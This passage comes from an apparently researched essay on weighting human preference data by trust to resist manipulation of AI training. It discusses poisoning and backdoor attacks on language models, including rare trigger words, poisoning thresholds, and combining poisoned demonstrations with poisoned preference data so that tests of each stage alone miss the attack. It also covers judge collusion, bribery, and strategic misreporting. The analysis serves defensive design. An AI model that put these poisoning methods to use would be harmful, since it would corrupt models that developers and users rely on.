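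*PoisonBench* contains some indirect evidence for this explanation. Llama 3 8B's rate of mentioning the target brand rose by 6 percentage points when the trigger was an everyday question, but by 97 points when it was a word that looked out of place. This is possibly because honest examples rarely contain anything like the odd word, so they don't interfere with what the model learns about it.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that mentions rose exponentially. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but an exponential curve is almost flat at the start, and on their fitted curves, poisoning one example in 10,000 increases the original rate of mentions by less than a twentieth. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples changed together, and the experiment can't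 show which one mattered.

Honest feedback can therefore probably outweigh attacks on common questions more easily than attacks on obscure ones. Thousands of honest judges may have a view on how blunt criticism of a poem should be, but very few will ever compare answers about a small company or a minor politician. A hundred hostile comparisons might then be the only ones on that subject in the training data.

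### Attacks across training stages

Later training can remove much of what an attacker has taught a model. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of the correct behavior, the backdoor became much weaker but didn't disappear. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied models that had learned a bias from planted public comments. Ordinary instruction training left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

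*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack can return after later training seems to have removed it. The researchers poisoned the demonstrations, which are example answers that a model learns to imitate before it trains on preferences. Clean preference training then reduced the attack's success to nearly zero, but if the preference data was also partly poisoned, the two attacks reinforced each other. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data for DPO alone worked 92.8% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the relevant demonstrations (only about 23) and 1% of the preference data worked every time.

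With a separate reward model, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but it succeeded in the larger models when combined with poisoned demonstrations. A developer who tested each stage separately would have concluded that both were safe.

If the people who compare answers also write demonstrations, as the contractors for WebGPT did, trust weights on their comparisons do not limit the influence of their demonstrations. A developer would have to weight or check the demonstrations too.

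### The arithmetic of a small weight

If a developer gives untrusted accounts a weight of 0.01, 100 identical comparisons from those accounts add as much to the weighted loss as one comparison at weight 1. The simplest prediction is that an attacker who would otherwise need 100 hostile comparisons would then need 10,000. No published experiment seems to have tested this by training a language model on hostile feedback at different weights.

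Yang and colleagues prove something close to it for a simple form of DPO, in which fixed features of an answer determine how likely the model is to give it. They consider an attacker who reverses the recorded choices in existing comparisons. If z is the margin by which the model favors the originally preferred answer, reversing the choice changes the loss from −log σ(z) to −log σ(−z), and

$$-\log \sigma(-z) = -\log \sigma(z) + z$$

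So the reversal simply adds z to the loss. In this simple model, z changes at a constant rate as the parameters change. Each reversal therefore pulls on the parameters with the same force throughout training, and the forces of several reversals add up. To move the model exactly to a chosen target, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals, where ‖g‖ measures how hard the original data pull the model away from the target, and β is the multiple that DPO applies to its log-probability ratios. If every reversed comparison has weight w, each one pulls only w times as hard, and the minimum becomes ‖g‖/(2βw). A weight of 0.01 makes it 100 times as large, as long as the rest of the data pull as hard as before.

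In a real language model, the force of each reversal changes as the model learns, so this proof no longer applies.

### When nobody contradicts the attacker

Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while counting one animal's pictures up to 256 times as heavily as the other's. At first the weights strongly affected which animal the networks tended to predict, but after 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. The effect also faded in BERT, an early language model, when they trained it to recognise sentences with the same meaning. This is the closest experiment to the one a developer would need, though it weighted categories rather than people and involved no attack.

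*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why this happens with losses like the one for reward models. If a model can fit all its examples, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident about each of them. The weights then change how fast training converges, but not the model it converges to. If the examples contradict one another, the model can't fit them all, and the weights determine which ones it fits better.

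A single pair of answers shows how much this matters. Suppose only an attacker has compared them, with a total weight of w, and training can change the reward gap d between them freely. If the gap starts at zero and training takes small steps, then

$$d + e^{d} = 1 + wt$$

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets their size. The next table converts the gap into the predicted chance that a judge prefers the attacker's answer:

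| Training time t | Attacker has weight 1 | Attacker has weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

The small weight makes the attack take 100 times as long but doesn't stop it. However, if one honest judge with weight 1 prefers the other answer, the chance that the model gives the attacker's answer settles at about 1%, no matter how long training lasts.

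Developers usually make only a few passes through preference data, so weights should keep much of their effect. A penalty on large parameters also helps, because it stops the model from growing ever more confident. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the weights' influence, though the amount depends on the penalty's strength as well as the weights. Having trusted judges compare some of the same answers as untrusted judges would be more reliable, especially on obscure topics.

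A developer could also use the weights as probabilities. Before training, the developer would keep each untrusted comparison with a probability of 1% and discard the rest, instead of multiplying the loss of each one by 0.01. On average this gives the same loss, but about 99 of every 100 hostile comparisons never reach the model. The chance that four or more of the 100 get through is about 2%. The drawback is that this also discards about 99% of what honest newcomers contributed.

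### How training can distort the weights

One result from Souly and colleagues suggests that small weights may protect a model less than proportionally. When they cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of hostile examples needed rose from 20 to 90. It would have risen to 320 if each example's effect had shrunk in proportion. A lower learning rate also weakens honest examples, so it is an imperfect substitute for a lower weight. But if weights followed the same trend, an attacker whose feedback had a weight of 0.01 would need about 12 times as many hostile examples, rather than 100 times as many.

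The optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the model, could weaken the effect of giving hostile feedback a low trust weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent updates. If both honest and hostile examples affect a parameter, the hostile examples' effect stays small by comparison. If almost nothing except hostile examples affects it, as might happen with a rare trigger word, their low weight also shrinks the typical size, so dividing by it largely cancels the weight.

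Batches, the small groups of examples that models learn from at each step, can cause a similar problem. Some training code divides each batch's loss by the total weight in it, so a batch containing only comparisons with weight 0.01 would have as much influence as one with full weights. Shuffling the data makes such batches rare, and dividing by a fixed number avoids the problem.

Spreading the same influence over more training steps might also help an attacker. In some tests, Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more hostile examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of steps on hostile data for the attack to work. One hundred hostile comparisons at weight 0.01 produce up to a hundred small steps, instead of the single large step produced by one comparison at full weight.

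Some hostile examples may also contribute more to an attack than others. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that 8% of the hostile pictures were responsible for an attack's success when an image model learned from scratch, compared with about 90% when the researchers adapted an already trained model. If preference data are more like the first case, an attacker could submit the few examples that matter from the most trusted account and use the other accounts for harmless work.

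Finally, low weights also reduce the influence of honest feedback that might have offset the attack. Suppose untrusted accounts submit 100 hostile comparisons and 10,000 honest ones, and trusted judges submit another 1,000. Without weights, the hostile share is 0.9%. Giving every untrusted account a weight of 0.01 lowers it to 0.09%, which is only a tenfold reduction even though each hostile comparison counts a hundredth as much. On topics that trusted judges never cover, the weighting doesn't change the hostile share.

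Removing suspicious examples can also make a model less accurate. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a defense that discarded the 6.3% of examples that a poisoned model fitted worst. After retraining, the model still misclassified 35.2% of the targeted inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3%.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. A developer could train three copies of the same model, one on 100 hostile comparisons at weight 0.01, one on a single hostile comparison at full weight, and one on 10,000 at weight 0.01. The developer could then repeat the test on topics where honest judges disagree with the attacker.

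### What an attacker needs, and what a trusted judge has

The limits on fake accounts and colluding groups restrict an attacker's share of the total weight. If the number of hostile examples matters more, the same share becomes more dangerous as the dataset grows. The next table uses 100 comparisons of average weight as a rough threshold for a successful attack. It assumes EigenTrust with a restart probability of 0.2, and that each judge's comparisons together count in proportion to the judge's trust score:

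| Comparisons in the dataset | Share of weight equal to 100 comparisons | Share of genuine trust an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 1.4 million (as for Llama 2) | 0.007% | 0.002% |

The threshold is only a guess for large modern models, and it is probably far too low for questions that many honest judges have a view on. But on an obscure topic, a trust network with 100,000 comparisons could be vulnerable if it misplaces 1/4,000 of its trust.

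A trusted judge who turns hostile does not need to earn more trust. If influence is proportional to weight, a judge with five times the average weight needs only 20 comparisons to have the effect of an ordinary judge's 100. The roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT handled about 800 prompts each on average. At equal weights, a contractor who needed 100 hostile comparisons, one per prompt, would have to answer dishonestly on about one prompt in eight, which spot checks might reveal. With five times the weight, the contractor would have to do so on only about one prompt in 40 and could answer the rest honestly.

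## How influence concentrates, and what that does to the result

Trust can concentrate in a few judges without any attack. People notice judges who already have standing and vouch for them more often, which adds to their standing and gives their own vouches more weight.

### How small leads grow

Suppose two equally good judges, Ana and Ben, have one vouch each. Every newcomer vouches for one of them, and the chance of choosing Ana equals her share of the vouches so far. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. The shares eventually settle, but every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of the two ends up with more than three quarters of the vouches. Early luck matters most. If Ana gets the first three new vouches, she has four out of five, and her expected final share is 80%.

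The result depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. If the chance of choosing Ana rises with the square of her vouches, one of the two eventually gets every new vouch. If it rises with the square root, the shares drift back to 50–50.

Real networks also gain new members. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, trace models of this kind, which they call "rich-gets-richer" or cumulative advantage, to work by Yule, Simon, Price, and Barabási and Albert. In a simple version, 10% of vouches go to someone who has none yet, and the rest go to people in proportion to the vouches they already have. A person with k of the t vouches so far then receives the next one with probability 0.9k/t. If their first vouch was number t₀, they can expect to have roughly

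$$k(t) \approx \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{0.9}$$

After a million vouches, someone who received the 100th has about 4,000, someone who received the 10,000th has 63, and someone who received the 100,000th has 8. The model does not assume that the person with 4,000 vouches is a better judge than the other two.

The feedback loop that concentrates influence comes from people who see the trust scores, or the reputations behind them, and then decide whom to vouch for. EigenTrust's calculation doesn't create this loop by itself, because a fixed set of vouches gives fixed scores.

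### Songs and comments

Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether someone became popular through luck or merit, because events can't be rerun. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by letting popularity develop separately in several groups at once. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

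In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. Inequality was greater in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity, than in the first, which arranged them at random. The winners also differed more from world to world than they would have by chance. The best songs (those most popular in the group without counts) never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

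Inequality in each world stayed fairly stable as more people arrived, so in this setting the feedback didn't lead to one song taking over completely. Salganik and Watts later repeated the experiment with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different, and got similar results.

A single early vote can have a lasting effect. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly gave each of 101,281 comments on a news discussion site similar to Reddit one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote. The fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

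The fake downvote had no lasting effect. It attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises the researchers' explanation that any early vote, up or down, drew more people into voting, and that people on this site preferred to vote positively.

The effect also depended on the topic. According to MIT News, upvotes attracted more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun".

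Vouching for a person takes much more thought than downloading a song or upvoting a comment, so people may follow the crowd less when they vouch. But they may also follow it more, because listeners can judge a song in a few minutes, while someone asked to vouch for a rater of AI answers may have little to go on except the rater's reputation. The experiments suggest that attackers would do best to promote their accounts early, and that a developer should be more suspicious of early praise than of early criticism.

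### Measured concentration

The best record of what happens when people can hand their influence to others comes from Germany's Pirate Party, a small party that grew out of a movement for freer copyright laws. From 2010 its members debated policy on LiquidFeedback, a website that uses liquid democracy. In this system, you can vote on a proposal yourself or delegate your vote to another member, who can pass it on along with any other votes they hold. Members could delegate all their votes, or only those in one policy area or on one issue, and take them back at any time.

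Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations from August 2010 to November 2013 on a site where members could delegate their votes to one another. Only 38 of the 13,836 registered users ever held more than 100 delegations. *Der Spiegel* reported that the vote of one of them, a linguistics professor, was "like a decree". The distribution of delegations also became more unequal over time. Early on there were more small groups whose members delegated to one another, but later most delegations went to a few "super-voters" who didn't delegate back.

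However, when Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 84.9% of results stayed the same. Super-voters tended to vote with the majority, and when their weight was enough to decide a vote, they reversed the result only about a third of the time. Kling and colleagues suggest that this was because members chose their delegates responsibly, everyone could see how the delegates voted, and delegates could lose their delegations immediately. They also warn that people who have not used their power so far may still use it later.

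Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegate 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members. They evidently chose delegates for reasons other than shared opinions. This is encouraging for trust networks, because a network of this kind would not simply measure agreement.

But the concentration itself did some harm. Members began to question whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many stopped using the site.

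Influence can also concentrate when every vote has the same weight, because some people vote far more often. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million Community Notes ratings by 1.3 million people. About 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes everything, rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and was 0.79 in 2025. The most active raters were also the most politically one-sided and kept returning to posts by the same people.

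The researchers then reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. Leaving out ten people removed 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that the algorithm had rated helpful. When they left out 10,000 people, about 0.8% of all raters, only 69% of the notes rated unhelpful in either the original or the new run were rated unhelpful in both.

Ten people can matter this much among 1.3 million because the average note has only about 84 ratings. A developer who collects preference data should therefore measure concentration on each topic as well as in the whole dataset. But Nudo and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the same number of ratings from random people, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from who these raters were and how much from losing so many ratings. X has a partial safeguard, a check that leaves out its most active raters.

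### Votes that grow with reputation

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people seeking the most effective ways to do good, gives more voting power to members with more karma, which is the total of the votes their posts and comments have received. In a debate started by a member called Henry, his ordinary vote counted for 2 points and his "strong" vote for 6. A member with 10 to 100 karma had votes worth 1 and 2, and another member's strong vote was worth 9.

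Supporters argued that karma is an imperfect but useful record of who has contributed good work, and that these people tend to recognise good work by others. The system also makes fake accounts less useful and reduces moderators' work. One member thought it had probably served the forum well when the number of users grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022. Others said that well-argued posts with unpopular conclusions still got plenty of upvotes. They also pointed out that the member with the second most upvotes was a prominent critic of the movement's main institutions.

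Henry worried about groupthink. If people upvote what they agree with, those who hold the dominant view get more karma, which gives them more power to upvote that view. Another member said that this gives people a reason to vote on an author's future influence rather than on the post itself. He reported that after he took an unpopular position, people downvoted his older posts, which reduced his voting power. He added that the debate was probably biased toward the current system, because people who disliked it had left.

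One commenter showed how the feedback loop could work with two groups, of 67 and 33 people, who upvote only their own side. At first, posts by the larger group get twice as much karma. If voting power is proportional to karma, each of its members soon has twice the power, so their posts get four times as much karma, then eight times, then sixteen. The commenter proposed basing voting power on the number of different people who have upvoted a member, minus the number who have downvoted them, which would limit the larger group's advantage to four to one. On the real forum, voting power grows much more slowly than karma, which weakens the loop. Several members wanted to weaken it further by capping voting power, for example at the level of someone with 1,000 karma.

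Another problem was that members could decide for themselves when to cast strong votes. If nine people give a comment ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each, and three people give it strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7, the comment's score is −6 and the forum may hide it. Preference data can have the same problem if judges say how strongly they prefer an answer and the developer gives strong preferences more weight.

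Neither side had a test that could settle the argument. One member compared the forum with a Reddit community on the same subject, where all votes are equal, and found the discussion there "not great". But he wasn't sure whether the voting system or the people caused this.

### A thousand judges who count as forty

Suppose 1,000 people judge AI answers, and ten of them hold half the weight. If the weights are equal within each group, each of the ten has 5% and each of the other 990 has about 0.05%. The effective number of judges is then

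$$\frac{1}{10 \times 0.05^2 + 990 \times (0.5/990)^2} = \frac{1}{0.025 + 0.00025} \approx 40$$

This number has a statistical meaning. If judges make independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their weighted average is as large as the error in a plain average of that many judges. The next table shows the margin of error (one standard deviation) when the developer wants to know what share of the public prefers the blunt criticism of the poem, and opinion is close to evenly split:

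| Weight held by the top ten of 1,000 | Effective number of judges | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (everyone equal) | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 550 | 2.1 points |
| 25% | 147 | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 80% | 16 | 12.7 points |

Recruiting more people doesn't help if the same ten keep half the weight. With a million other judges, the effective number is still 40.

The calculation treats the top ten as a random sample of the public. If trusted people have different tastes from everyone else, the result will also be biased, which the effective number doesn't measure. Concentration can still be worthwhile if the ten are much better judges than the rest, but not if their high scores come from early luck.

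### When a crowd finds the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved when a large group of people who listen to one another will reach the truth. Each person starts with an independent guess at some unknown quantity. The guesses contain errors, but the errors don't lean in either direction. Everyone then repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of people they pay attention to, possibly including themselves. If the network is well enough connected, they all end up with the same opinion, which is

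$$\sum_j s_j\, x_j$$

where x_j is person j's original guess and s_j is that person's influence. The influences add up to 1 and follow the same equation as EigenTrust scores without the restart, with attention in place of trust. A developer who weights judges by those scores therefore gets the same answer as if the judges had talked until they all agreed.

The theorem is that the final opinion gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows if, and only if, the largest individual influence shrinks to zero. The proof is short. If every guess lies between 0 and 1, no guess has a variance above 1/4. Because no one's influence exceeds the largest, s_max, the variance of the final opinion is at most

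$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_j s_j^2 \;\le\; \frac{s_{\max}}{4}$$

which vanishes when s_max does. If s_max doesn't vanish, the most influential person's error never averages out, no matter how many others join.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of the effective number of judges, which grows without limit exactly when the largest influence, s_max, shrinks to zero. This is because the sum of the squared influences lies between s_max² and s_max.

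A single popular person can keep a crowd from reaching the truth. Suppose everyone divides their attention equally between themselves and one celebrity, who listens equally to everyone. The celebrity's influence stays at about a third, even in a crowd of a billion. Golub and Jackson show that small groups can have the same effect. They call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least some fixed share of attention, directly or through a chain of other people. A crowd fails to reach the truth exactly when it has a prominent group whose size stays limited as the crowd grows.

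EigenTrust's seeds are such a group, because the restart guarantees them at least a fraction a of the weight, where a is the restart probability. If there are m seeds, the sum of squared weights is at least a²/m, so

$$\text{effective number of judges} \;\le\; \frac{m}{a^2}$$

With a restart probability of 0.2 and five seeds, a crowd of any size counts as at most 125 people. A trust network needs seeds to keep out fake accounts, but the same seeds limit how much it can learn from a crowd. Lowering the restart probability helps the crowd but also helps attackers:

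| Restart probability | Seeds needed for 10,000 effective judges | Attacker's weight if fakes get 10% of genuine trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 25 | 66% |
| 0.1 | at least 100 | 47% |
| 0.2 | at least 400 | 29% |
| 0.5 | at least 2,500 | 9% |

The best solution is probably to add seeds as the crowd grows, although someone has to check each one. Solidago can have thousands of seeds because it accepts everyone with a vetted email address as a seed. Its cap on individual trust scores keeps the effective number from falling below the total trust in the network.

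Golub and Jackson assume that there is a truth to find and that people's first guesses are independent. If people share an error, it won't average out even if everyone has equal influence. For questions of taste, such as the poem, the closest equivalent of the truth is the public's average preference. The theorem then applies only if people's influence is unrelated to their taste.

### The dispute over liquid democracy

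In liquid democracy, people who know little about a question can delegate their votes to those who know more. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) showed in *Liquid Democracy* that this can make decisions worse, even if everyone delegates only to people who are more likely to be right.

A simple example is a star-shaped network. The person in the center is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two thirds of the time and knows only the person in the center. If everyone votes directly, the majority in a group of 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If everyone delegates to the center, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is, because one person makes every decision.

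Trust weights can fail in the same way, although vouching for someone doesn't use up your own vote. Suppose everyone in a large star is a seed, the restart probability is 0.2, everybody vouches for the center, and the center vouches for everyone else equally. The center then has 44% of the weight. When the center is wrong, about two thirds of the others are right, but they lose because they have only 37% of the weight. The group is again right only 80% of the time. The others can overrule the center only if its share is below a quarter, which requires a restart probability above two thirds.

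Kahng and colleagues also studied "local" rules, under which each voter's decision to delegate depends only on whom they know and which of those people are clearly more competent. They proved that no local rule can both do noticeably better than direct voting in at least some large groups and ensure that any harm it does shrinks toward zero as groups grow. If a local rule ever helps, there is a network in which it gives a few people so many votes that their mistakes decide the outcome.

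Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reply that such networks are special cases. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone else, since people may have heard of experts they don't know personally. Voters' competence varies at random. They show that delegation is safe in large groups if the largest number of votes held by one person becomes a vanishing share of the total, and if the average competence behind each vote rises by a fixed amount. They then prove that three patterns of delegation meet both conditions:

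| Who delegates | To whom | Most votes one person holds among n voters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the same probability | A random person who is more competent | A vanishing share of n |
| Less competent people more often | A random person | At most a multiple of log n |
| Everyone with the same probability | Anyone, but more often a competent person | At most a multiple of log n |

The proof for the first pattern uses preferential attachment, the process behind the earlier model of vouches. Voters arrive in order, with the most competent first. Each newcomer who delegates picks an earlier arrival at random, and if that person has already delegated, the new vote goes to whoever controls theirs. A delegate who controls a third of the votes so far therefore has a one in three chance of getting the next delegated vote.

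A voter's share of the total can shrink toward zero as the electorate grows and still be large in practice. If each of n voters delegates with probability p, the most competent voter collects about n^p votes on average. Among a million voters, that is about 1,100 votes when p is 0.5, which is harmless, but about 260,000, or a quarter of the total, when p is 0.9.

People may well delegate too much. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) reports two experiments in which groups could delegate, abstain or all vote. Participants delegated very often, and in the experiment with precise predictions they delegated two to three times as often as was best for the group. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which reviews these experiments, notes that groups were most often right when everyone voted, slightly less often when people could abstain, and much less often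 when they could delegate. Abstaining worked better than delegating because it left the decision to everyone who still voted, rather than to a few chosen experts.

The defense also leaves out visible popularity, since in all three patterns people choose a delegate without regard to how many votes that person already has. Users of LiquidFeedback could see who was popular, and delegations there became more concentrated over time. Halpern and colleagues are probably right that delegation doesn't inevitably fail, but their results are more reassuring for a system that hides delegates' popularity. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) proposes one that encrypts all delegations until voting ends.

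Other work suggests ways to make delegation less concentrated. Kahng and colleagues avoid their negative result by capping how many votes one person can hold, but Halpern and colleagues object that a central authority would have to monitor and enforce the cap. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) lets voters name several acceptable delegates and uses an algorithm to choose among them so that votes are spread out, which greatly lowers the largest weight any delegate holds.

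*Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) shows that long chains of delegation matter less if people sometimes take their votes back. If each person along a chain leaves their delegation in place with probability p, a chain of any length adds at most

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

votes on average to the person at its end. At p = 0.5 the limit is one vote, and at p = 0.8 it is four, as in the bounds for PageRank and LipschiTrust. This protects against long chains, but not against a celebrity to whom 10,000 people delegate directly.

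### Who holds the power

Whoever runs a trust network has more influence than anyone in it. In the four-person network, moving the seed from A to B was enough to make the gentle answer win. The formula that turns scores into weights matters too, and it looks like a purely technical choice. The next table keeps A as the seed and changes only that formula:

| Weight of each judge | A's share | Share for the blunt answer | Reward lead of the blunt answer |
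|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the trust score | 36% | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| Trust score | 47% | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| Square of the trust score | 67% | 68.4% | 0.77 |

A developer could try several weighting formulas and keep the one that produces the model it likes best, without overruling any judge. Choosing which contractors to hire gives the developer similar power, but a trust network can make the result look like the public's own choice, so people may be less likely to question it. The developer could prevent suspicion that it picked the formula for its results by publishing the formula and the rule for choosing seeds before it collects any comparisons.

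The power of the most trusted judges makes them worth attacking. In the example of 1,000 judges, each of the top ten has as much weight as 99 ordinary judges. Suppose the blunt answer leads by 52% to 48%. An attacker who bribes, threatens or hacks one of the top ten on the winning side can switch that judge's vote, and the blunt answer then loses by 47% to 53%. With equal weights, the attacker would have to switch 21 votes. An attacker who controls a trusted account can also use it to vouch for other accounts.

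The developer then has to decide how much to reveal. On LiquidFeedback, members could see how their delegates voted, which Kling and colleagues think helped keep super-voters honest. But public votes also let a briber check that a bribed delegate voted as agreed. Preference data is usually private, so neither a briber nor the people who vouched for a judge can easily check it. Publishing the seeds' names would show attackers whom to approach, but keeping them secret would prevent outsiders from checking whether the seeds all share the developer's views. An independent auditor could see the names without publishing them, although the public would then have to trust the auditor.

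## Other ways to limit manipulation, and what they cost

Trust weights limit how much influence an account can have, but they don't give its owner a reason to answer honestly. Once judges understand how a developer combines their feedback, some can get a result they prefer by lying, as the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. They don't need fake accounts or accomplices to do this.

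### Judges who misreport their preferences

A training method is strategyproof if no judge can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the other judges do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences don't have this property. Their example works well for the poem. Suppose Mara cares only about how specific the criticism is, and Tom only about how gentle it is. The mixed answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, while the harsh answer scores 0.75 for specificity and 0 for gentleness. The developer picks the answer with the higher total value according to the two judges' reports:

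| Mara's report | Total for mixed answer | Total for harsh answer | Chosen | Mara's real benefit | Tom's real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: indifferent to gentleness | 1 | 0.75 | mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False: dislikes gentleness | 0.5 | 0.75 | harsh | 0.75 | 0 |

Mara can tell this lie in ordinary comparisons by choosing the harsher of two equally specific answers. In the worst case, one judge can eliminate almost all of everyone else's benefit by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

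Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k judges, any method that prevents such lies (a "strategyproof" method) will in some cases achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting with three or more possible outcomes. It shows that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or restrict the choice to two fixed outcomes. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can only mix rules of these two kinds.

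Suppose each of 40 judges values a different favorite answer at 1 and the other judges' favorites at 0, but they all value the same second choice at almost 1. That second choice has a total value of nearly 40. If one judge decides, the chosen answer has a total value of 1, and a rule that allows only two fixed answers may exclude the shared second choice. Real preferences are rarely arranged this badly, so the loss should usually be smaller.

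Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid most of this loss by making stronger assumptions. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, and the developer estimates how much weight each judge gives to each feature. The method then trains the model on the median weight for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation errors. If three judges give gentleness weights of −1, 0.2 and 1, the median is 0.2. The judge at 1 could claim a weight of 100 without changing the median, and claiming a weight below 0.2 would only move it further from 1.

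This works only if the model can adjust each feature independently, which it can't do if the mixed and harsh answers are the only ones available. Suppose two judges replace Tom. Both value specificity at −0.1, but one values gentleness at 1 and the other at −0.5. If Mara is truthful, the medians are −0.1 for specificity and 0 for gentleness, and the mixed answer narrowly wins. If she claims to value gentleness at −1, the gentleness median falls to −0.5 and the harsh answer wins.

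The method also needs a lot of data. A judge's possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that judge makes, so cutting the gain to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons. If the number of judges doubles, each judge has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the bound on estimation error constant.

The proof of good performance also relies on the median being close to the average, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If nine judges value a feature at 0.1 and the tenth judge values it at −2, the average is −0.11 but the median is 0.1. Because the median is barely affected by extreme values, it protects against people who exaggerate but also ignores how strongly some people really do feel.

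In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse two simpler strategyproof methods, again assuming that preferences are weighted sums of known features. One takes a vote on each question the model will face and ignores how strongly people feel. The other, random dictatorship, picks one judge at random and follows that judge's preferences. Both start from a full description of each judge's preferences, which a developer could only estimate.

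Random dictatorship also treats minorities better than ordinary training does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% the other, reinforcement learning without a drift penalty produces a model that always gives the first answer. Random dictatorship gives the second answer 49% of the time, and no group can get its favorite answer more often than its share of the judges allows.

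A developer who keeps only the totals for each pair of answers can't run this lottery, because the totals don't show how many judges rank each answer first. If half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair is tied 50–50. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but the favorites are A and C in the first case and B and C in the second. Kim and colleagues instead work out which population shares are consistent with the totals and choose a policy that roughly fits them. Their guarantees are weaker than the lottery's, but they still limit how much a group can gain by lying, and the limit depends on the group's size.

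None of these methods deals with fake accounts, because someone with ten accounts gets ten votes or ten lottery tickets. Trust weights could help if the developer took a weighted median or drew judges with probabilities proportional to their trust scores. Honest comparisons would remain the best policy under the same assumptions, as long as the comparisons didn't affect the weights, but people could still lie about whom they trust.

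### Paying for honest answers

Money can make honesty worthwhile without restricting how the developer combines opinions so severely. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask judges to divide 100% between the possible answers instead of choosing one. The developer then charges each judge for the harm that their report does to the others. If P_j is judge j's report, q is the combined result and d measures the distance between two opinions, the charge for judge i is

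$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, q) \;-\; \min_{p} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p)$$

The first sum is the distance between the result and everyone else's opinions, and the second is the smallest that distance could have been if only those opinions had counted. Park and colleagues prove that, with this charge and the matching rule for combining reports, each judge does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report.

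A simple version uses the average as the result and the squared difference as the distance. Suppose there are ten judges. Most give the blunt answer 20%, but one or two dissenters think it deserves 60%. A dissenter wants the total cost, in the last column, to be as low as possible:

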